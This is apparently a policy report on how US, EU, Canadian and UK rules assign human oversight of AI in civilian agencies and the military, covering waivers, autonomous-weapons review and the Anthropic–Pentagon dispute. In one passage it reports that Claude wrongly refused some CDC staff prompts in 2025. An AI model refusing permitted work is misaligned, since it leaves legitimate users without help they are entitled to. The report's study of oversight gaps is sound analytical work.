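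- **Provide human oversight** suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- **Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal**, when appropriate, to people whom the decision affects.
- **Invite feedback** from users and the public, and take it into account.

The signature is probably the most useful of these for settling who is responsible, since it identifies a person who accepted the risk before anything went wrong. The oversight requirement is much vaguer because the agency decides what is "suitable". M-25-21 also directs agency heads to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". An official close to the programme knows it well but may also be under the most pressure to launch it.

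Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, has to recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process comes from the Biden administration's memorandum, and that the explicit public disclosure requirement is new.

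Agencies can avoid the practices in two other ways. An official can exempt a use on OMB's list from all seven by determining that it isn't high-impact. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, and people can opt in or out where possible.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that neither complies with the practices nor is covered by an exemption. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue just because an agency skipped its impact assessment. They would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to due process. The EU's Act, by contrast, will let someone significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in it.

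### What the US buying rules add

An agency that lacks access to a system can't test or monitor it, so M-25-22 requires contracts to secure that access. The memo covers solicitations from 30 September 2025 onward and later renewals of older contracts. Before buying, an agency must identify foreseeable uses and say, where practicable, whether any is likely to be high-impact. It must also test the proposed products as far as it can.

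The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the system using its own data, which the vendor should not have access to beforehand. It must also bar the vendor from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent, and include protections against dependence on one supplier. Some terms that directly affect control are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. If an agency omits both terms, its system could gain an ability that nobody there chose to give it.

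Both memoranda still applied in late 2026. The White House's July list of OMB memoranda included both and showed no replacement for either. The administration has since added to them. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies to write the memorandum's principles into contracts for language models and to update their buying policies by 11 March 2026. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must now supply their acceptable use policies and documents on training, risks and test scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

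The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal buying, went further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government suspend a language model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its output significantly worse. Contracts with this clause therefore require some of the notice that M-25-22 left optional.

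### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems followed the minimum practices. (Brookings puts the deadline at 15 April.) Agencies had a weak record on earlier AI requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories of AI uses it examined for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Only 10 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had met all the AI requirements that then applied to them.

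The number of AI uses reported by the Department of Veterans Affairs then grew from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024, according to a GAO director's testimony, *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025). In September 2025, seven months before the deadline, the department was still working towards the new requirements and had not fixed the errors GAO had found in its AI inventory.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, did not meet some of the new requirements. It published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes an advisory, made public in September, in which the agency's inspector general found that it had no finished AI strategy and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met. The SBA agreed to all six recommendations.

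The advisory also exposed a disagreement over how to classify a tool for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency was piloting the tool under a $300,000 contract with Palantir, and the pilot was missing from its inventory. The inspector general considered the tool high-impact, but managers disagreed, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, because M-25-21 lists both loans and fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Still, the agency followed the managers' view until an auditor examined the tool.

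M-25-21 presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the hiring decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that tools which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside this category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The distinction depends on what counts as support. If a tool scores a thousand applicants and a manager reads only the top fifty files, the scores have in practice decided the outcome for the other 950.

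The Department of Homeland Security has claimed the widest discretion. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's revised directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

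The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which should preserve OMB's conditions when the department waives one of the seven minimum practices. This requirement gives less protection to the surveillance ban, because the ban is the department's own rule and has no counterpart among those practices. Who can lift the ban matters in practice because the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that could monitor a million people.

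These cases show what can go wrong at particular agencies, but not how many of the government's high-impact systems comply. Better paperwork also won't make up for cuts that limit human oversight. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

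### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and has revised it since. The directive sets rules for when software may decide without direct human involvement, which OMB leaves to each agency. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system on one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. Other duties increase with the level, and a level IV system needs Treasury Board approval.

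This has a clear advantage over the US approach. A Canadian department that wants software to make a high-impact decision alone can't just declare its oversight suitable, because the policymaker has already ruled that out. But the department answers the questionnaire itself, so it still has an incentive to underrate a system. Federal departments are completing their assessments "slowly but steadily", according to Raso (2024) in *Responsible AI*.

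Raso, a law professor at McGill University, also gives a reason to doubt that any scale can fully capture the human role. In digital government, software, officials and institutions produce a decision together, and it is sometimes unclear how much AI contributed. A rule that a person must make the final decision works best when an observer can tell which step was final. When software sorts the files, drafts the reasons and proposes the result, the person may sign last but change very little.

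### One fraud detector under two sets of rules

An agency might use a tool to score people receiving a disability benefit for signs of fraud and send the highest scores to investigators. The first legal question is how to classify the tool. Under the EU's AI Act, it should count as high-risk if the agency uses the scores to revoke or reclaim benefits. The supplier might claim the Act's exemption for some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but that exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, and scoring claimants on their behaviour and circumstances is almost certainly profiling. The Act's separate exception for detecting financial fraud doesn't apply either, because it belongs to the entry on credit scoring.

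In the United States, OMB's presumption covers fraud detection, but an agency can still argue that a score is not a principal basis for any decision until an investigator has looked at the case. That argument is weak if a high score automatically freezes a payment, and stronger if the score is one of several reasons to open a file. The memoranda bind only federal agencies, so a state that runs its own benefit programme could use the same tool without following them.

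If the tool falls within both regimes, the decisions divide as follows. The EU column describes the rules that apply from December 2027.

| Step | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the tool | Provider, subject to challenge by national authorities | Agency official, whom the chief AI officer can overrule |
| Design the means of oversight | Provider | Agency, using what the vendor offers and the contract requires |
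| Check it before use | Provider assesses its own compliance | Agency tests it, with access that the contract secures |
| Assess effects on claimants | Agency, which notifies a national authority | Agency, with an internal reviewer and a signature accepting the risk |
| Set databases and permissions | Agency, following the provider's instructions | Agency |
| Act on a score | Investigator with the authority to disregard it | Trained investigator, under oversight the agency considers suitable |
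| Excuse the agency from a safeguard | Nobody in the agency | Chief AI officer, through a waiver |
| Respond to a claimant | Agency explains the tool's role | Agency offers human review and appeal, when appropriate |

In the EU, the provider has more to do, especially early on. The organisation that can change the product therefore has the duty to design oversight, but the first classification also comes from a company with a commercial interest in a low one. In the US, the agency makes nearly every choice, including whether to exempt itself. Its incentive is to avoid the work and delay that a high-impact label creates for the people who apply it.

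### What the rules leave to the deployer

Neither regime determines how much access or authority the agency gives the tool. The agency could let it read only claim files, or also connect it to bank and tax records. It could let the tool add names to a list, open investigations by itself, or suspend payments. All of these uses could involve the same model and carry the same legal label, but a wrongly suspended payment could leave someone without rent money before anyone has read the file.

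Since 2018, the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, has restricted decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing, although national law can authorise them. European legislatures therefore largely decide whether benefits can be suspended automatically. M-25-21 has no equivalent rule. A US federal agency could let software suspend a payment if the agency judged the oversight suitable, offered an appeal where appropriate and met the other minimum practices, unless the statute governing the benefit prevented it.

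The main check on later expansion is the rule about modifications. In the EU, an agency becomes the provider of a system if it makes a substantial change, meaning one that the original provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Giving a read-only fraud detector permission to stop payments could well qualify. Under M-25-21, a change in a system's function, scope or context that makes earlier evaluations misleading counts as a significant modification, and the agency must reassess the system. This could also apply when one office borrows another's tool. Bowman warned that at Homeland Security, where the new directive encourages offices to share models, the privacy analysis that justified the first office's use may not fit the second's.

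Both rules depend on someone in the agency recognising that a change is big enough to trigger them. An administrator who connects one more database may see it as a routine IT request, but ten such requests over two years can turn a tool that suggests cases into one that effectively decides them.

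## Limits set by law and command in the military

Most of the rules for civilian agencies do not apply to armed forces. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for military AI. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if an army lends an image-recognition system to the police for ordinary policing, the Act covers that use.

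In the United States, OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI don't cover "national security systems". Federal law defines these as systems involved in intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. GAO notes that the Defense Department is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies must submit. Outsiders therefore can't look up its AI uses as they can for a benefits agency.

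### The rules a commander works under

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack regardless of the technology used to plan it. Commanders may attack only combatants and military objectives. They must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, and must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. But no treaty sets a minimum amount of human involvement in choosing targets. The law therefore restricts the results of using an AI system more than it restricts the system's authority.

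Before a state adopts a new weapon, its lawyers should check that forces can use it lawfully. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but its policy requires legal reviews, including when a military department modifies an autonomous weapon. The requirement to review modifications matters for software because a supplier may update it many times a year.

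Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom military units may use force. They can be stricter than the law, and a commander can sometimes change them within hours. A requirement that a person confirm every target may exist only in these orders. If so, a command can remove it without changing the software or asking the provider.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, also sets limits for US forces. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

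The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision for keeping this ambiguity. According to a 2016 US statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the term is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't work in the same way as the crew of a drone searching for vehicles near a town. But such a flexible standard also makes it hard for anyone outside the command to show that an officer has breached it.

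A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The department must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department must also minimise failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

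The directive bans no type of weapon. As Lawfare explains, it determines when a weapon needs an extra level of scrutiny. The trigger is autonomy: the weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can watch and override it. But the directive exempts several kinds of use from senior review and leaves some systems out altogether. Some typical cases would fall as follows:

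| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the operator chose | Ordinary approval, as a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Supervised gun that shoots down rockets fired at a staffed base | Ordinary approval, as local defence against sudden or massed attacks |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed uncrewed ship from missiles | Ordinary approval, as defence of an uncrewed vessel |
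| Jammer that disables drones without physical force | Ordinary approval, as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tanks it finds | Senior review |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects people as targets | Senior review, because the exemptions for defence cover only attacks on objects |
| Malware that chooses its own targets | Outside the directive |
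| Planning software that drafts a target list | Outside the directive, if it is not part of a weapon system |

Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters that it excluded cyber weapons because other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

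### Two reviews and a waiver

Three officials must all approve a weapon that needs senior review before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first approval and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

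At the first review, the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They check whether the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and whether there is a credible plan for testing. They also need a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have assessed how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Training must be ready, along with a system for spotting changes in data, use or surroundings that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.

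A weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a particular function, need approval to use an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover. For instance, a commander would need approval to fire at people with a gun approved only for shooting down rockets.

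The organisation that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about whether the weapon needs senior review. A military department must document why it considers a weapon exempt, and it can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. Like civilian agencies that classify their own systems, the department may be tempted to choose the classification that avoids further scrutiny. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. Designers may also have kept their weapons just inside an exemption.

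Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in "cases of urgent military need". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, criticised the process for its lack of transparency. The fiscal 2025 defence act has since given Congress some insight by requiring annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. A waiver lifts the requirement for senior review, but the military departments still have to carry out legal reviews, and commanders still have to obey the law of war.

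### What counts as autonomous

The hardest arguments about the directive concern the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, because only autonomous weapons can require senior review. Gubrud (2015) argued that the original directive in effect permitted weapons that developers could classify as semi-autonomous, including those meant to kill people. The 2023 version leaves much the same opening. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and decide when to fire. The operator only has to keep control over which targets to attack. If the operator accepts nearly everything the weapon proposes, it still counts as semi-autonomous even though it is making most of the choices.

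The operator can also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class or model of tank does not. Just Security's article gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt down individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the operator's choice or making their own. The directive doesn't resolve this, and it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

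The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one definition, depending on their operating mode. Its example is C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortars. This is more of a problem for public debate than for the directive, which requires senior review of a weapon with both modes unless an exemption applies.

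Outsiders may not be able to tell which mode a force used. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Because the drone had apparently attacked without a data link to its operator, some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. The capability is decades old. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, which arguably made it autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

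Just Security's article recommends updating the directive's definitions without overhauling it. It also warns that better definitions of weapons may not be enough if autonomy lies mainly in the network that connects sensors, planning software and weapons. That could happen in what the company Scale AI describes as "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions over many steps. Suppose planning software finds a building and recommends an attack, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates. The missile is semi-autonomous and the software is not a weapon, so neither would need senior review, even if the software had shaped the decision more than the officer did.

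Confusion about the directive has probably restrained some projects too. A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while outside advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. Correcting the belief that such weapons were banned may lead officers to propose programmes they otherwise would not have. An expert told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version was meant partly to encourage projects by letting managers know which criteria they had to satisfy.

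### Orders to move faster

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force across the department. According to GAO, the strategy set new development timelines, required the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions, and emphasised a wartime footing. It also changed part of the department's definition of "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme must now use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a demand also at issue in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic.

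President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year afterwards. The update is partly meant to ensure that the systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command". The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order also tells agencies to end their contracts with AI suppliers that want to restrict what officials do with the products. The firm thinks the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

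The privacy group EPIC is more critical, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order supports constitutional rights and civil liberties in words only. But the instruction to update the directive doesn't itself remove any step from the review. The Pentagon could use the update to tighten a definition, add agentic systems or drop a required signature.

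The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the 2023 version of the directive appears to be the latest one in public, though anyone relying on its details can check the department's directives website for a newer one. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

Hegseth has also changed who manages these weapons. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

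The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets out a rapid timetable for it, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Creating a combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the memo's two signatories wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

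Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon is also seeking acquisition powers for it. It could then help to buy autonomous weapons, train people to use them and promote their rapid adoption. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies develop weapons and submit them for senior review, while other combatant commands mainly have duties as users. If the new command does both jobs, an updated directive should require it to submit weapons for review too.

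### What Congress may put into law

A directive is easy to change because a deputy secretary can sign a new one. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June, would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Senator Mark Kelly had sought a guarantee of human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

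The draft also makes the standard more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to supply adequate data for monitoring and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would have to maintain a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These requirements would help an investigator more than another definition of "appropriate" would, because they would leave evidence of what a weapon did and why.

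While setting these limits, the committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommends a robotics and autonomous systems command. The Republican majority accepted text that closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Arms Control Association notes that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

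After the committee's vote, both chambers still have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it before any of this becomes law. At the end of November, the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for the new command. Until the human judgment provisions become law, the department can change the equivalent rules itself.

### Nuclear weapons

The US commitment to human control is firmest for nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is law, and a later administration can change the policy.

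The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. A statute would be harder to reverse than a policy, but this prohibition covers fewer activities than the 2022 promise. The draft omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. A ban limited to the launch decision would also still allow AI to assess whether an attack is under way. A president might then personally make the final decision within minutes, based on a false alarm from software.

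### The UN talks and British policy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2013 its members agreed on a mandate for talks, and they later set up a standing group of government experts. The UN's 2023 *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security's article, written after the June 2026 presidential order, found that governments had not met the agenda's core goals, partly because they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

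Better wording would not be enough, because the convention's members decide by consensus and one government can block a result that nearly all the others want. The states that pressed for binding language in Geneva in March 2026 therefore needed the agreement of the governments they wanted to bind. A state that expects to gain from autonomous weapons, or fears that its rivals will develop them anyway, has reason to prefer vague definitions.

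British policy shows that the effect of a limit on autonomous weapons can depend on how a government defines them. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher level intent and direction", whose individual actions might be unpredictable. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that such a system would need something close to general AI, and that no state was likely to want it as a weapon. Under the British definition, a government could renounce autonomous weapons while developing many that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

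The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy treats as unacceptable any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The US directive instead sets conditions for developing and fielding a weapon. Because Britain has joined the 1977 protocol, its weapons reviews are required by treaty as well as by its own policy. British officials still have to decide what "context-appropriate" means, much as American officials have to interpret "appropriate levels".

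### What GAO found inside the Pentagon

GAO's report GAO-27-107837, published on 14 October 2026, provides the most detailed recent evidence on whether the Pentagon can carry out its own AI policies. It covers the department's Responsible AI programme, which extends well beyond weapons. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. The true total was probably higher because officials were still seeking information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

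The department's digital and AI office writes guidance, and the military services and agencies are supposed to put it into practice. In August 2025 the department moved this office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions, one of which was for an AI ethicist. Officials thought it unlikely that the division would fill the vacancies during the reorganisation.

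The council in which the services coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a set of generative AI tools. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning about other services' practices while it built its own governance system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again, but no charter sets out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete.

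GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, between June and August 2025. Each answered questions about one AI use, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI.

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, and three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, and four said no |
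| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Does guidance establish an oversight body, or has work on one begun? | Nine said yes |
| Has your organisation taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance? | Seven said yes |

Some respondents also described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the sensitive work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models.

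GAO cautions that the survey cannot represent the whole department. It covered ten uses, fewer than 3% of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported. Three of the ten offices did not know whether anyone would monitor their system. If GAO had chosen the uses at random, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It did not, so the true figure is even less certain. The survey can still show that particular gaps exist, because one such office is enough to establish that the problem is real. Most of the answers predate the January 2026 strategy, so they can't show whether the push for speed has made oversight better or worse.

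The figures on staffing and the council are stronger evidence because they describe the central programme. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both by email. But GAO's earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

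### The danger of moving too slowly

Supporters of faster adoption argue that caution also leads to deaths. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the June order as reflecting a growing view in the White House that the security agencies need to move faster. In Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made the same argument, saying the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ...".

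The argument is strong in some cases. If a swarm of drones attacks a base, a person who has to approve every shot may not have time to save the people inside. The War on the Rocks article notes that electronic warfare in Ukraine can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a weapon that depends on the pilot may become useless when a soldier needs it. GAO also reports that America's adversaries and competitors are investing heavily in military AI.

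However, Directive 3000.09 already gives commanders the most freedom when they are defending a base. A supervised system that protects people by shooting down drones doesn't need the two senior reviews. The urgency of defending a base is therefore a weak reason to drop the reviews for weapons that go out and search for targets, and a better reason to speed up testing and buying.

Safeguards do not always cause delay. According to GAO, the Defense Department's 2022 plan held that trust in AI would overcome hesitation and so speed up adoption. It is still a hypothesis that delay in adopting more autonomous weapons would harm the United States more than the weapons' failures would. Rivals' spending shows that they want such weapons, but not that weapons with less human control would win a war.

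### Why commanders might accept more risk

The opposing argument is that threat and competition will lead commanders to give AI systems riskier access than they otherwise would. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that this can happen even if no one in the chain of command is careless.

Suppose a command is deciding whether a person should confirm each target before a system fires. In a quiet month, the delay from confirmation gives an enemy attack a 0.5% chance of getting through and killing 50 people, an expected loss of 0.25 lives. Without confirmation, the system has a 1% chance of a mistaken strike that kills 50 people, an expected loss of 0.5 lives, so the command keeps the person in place. Then the threat grows, and the chance that the delay lets an attack through rises to 2%. The expected loss from delay is now one life, so removing the person looks safer, even though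 the system is no more reliable than before.

Removing the human confirmation step may be justified if the estimates of the threat and the system's failure rate are right. But intelligence reports may exaggerate the threat, or officers may underestimate the failure rate because nobody has tested the system in the conditions it will face. A command may also give less weight to a mistaken strike if the victims are foreign civilians rather than its own troops. Once one side removes the step, its opponent faces the same choice against a faster enemy, and both may end up with less human control and no lasting advantage in speed.

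The idea that competition leads commanders to give AI systems more permissions is a hypothesis. Stix and colleagues forecast that strategic pressure will expand AI systems' access. The Pentagon's recent decisions are consistent with that forecast: the "wartime footing" of the January strategy, the proposed cut to the testing office, and a Responsible AI council that lapsed while its officials worked on other priorities. But political leaders and central offices made these decisions, which don't show that a commander facing a greater threat gave a system more permissions.

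The opposite may happen in some units, because a weapon that fires at the wrong target can kill friendly troops or give away their position, which gives commanders a strong interest in reliability. Soldiers may also refuse to rely on a system they distrust, even when their superiors want them to use it. A serious test of the hypothesis would compare the permissions that similar units granted, and how often their systems failed, before and after a threat increased. The target selection records and incident database in the Senate committee's draft would supply some of this evidence, if Congress enacts those provisions and lets investigators see the results.

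## What providers can refuse: usage terms and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The company that supplies a model also sets limits on how agencies and military commands can use it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed two of these limits, first in negotiations and then in two federal courts. The case produced unusually clear testimony about how little a provider can enforce once its model runs on a military network.

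### How a provider limits use

The most direct way for a provider to limit the use of its technology is to refuse to sell it. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system. Other contractors took over, and the programme continued. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* treats the Anthropic dispute as a return of the same tensions.

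A provider that does sell can train the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It also trains Claude on a written "constitution" whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. These refusals apply wherever the model is used, but they are imprecise because the model usually can't verify who is asking. A question about a dangerous pathogen could come from an epidemiologist or a terrorist. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix this.

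Usage policies and contracts restrict the customer rather than the model, and providers can tailor them to particular customers. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

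If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can also monitor requests, block harmful ones and close a customer's account. And it can withhold newer models from a customer it no longer trusts.

### On a network the provider cannot see

Most of what a provider can do after the sale depends on a connection to the model, and a classified network removes that connection. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence of this. Its role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ends when it hands the model to the department or a contractor. It can't see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. The model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the department test before operational use.

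Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the negotiations, had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this, and the government later backed away from the claim.

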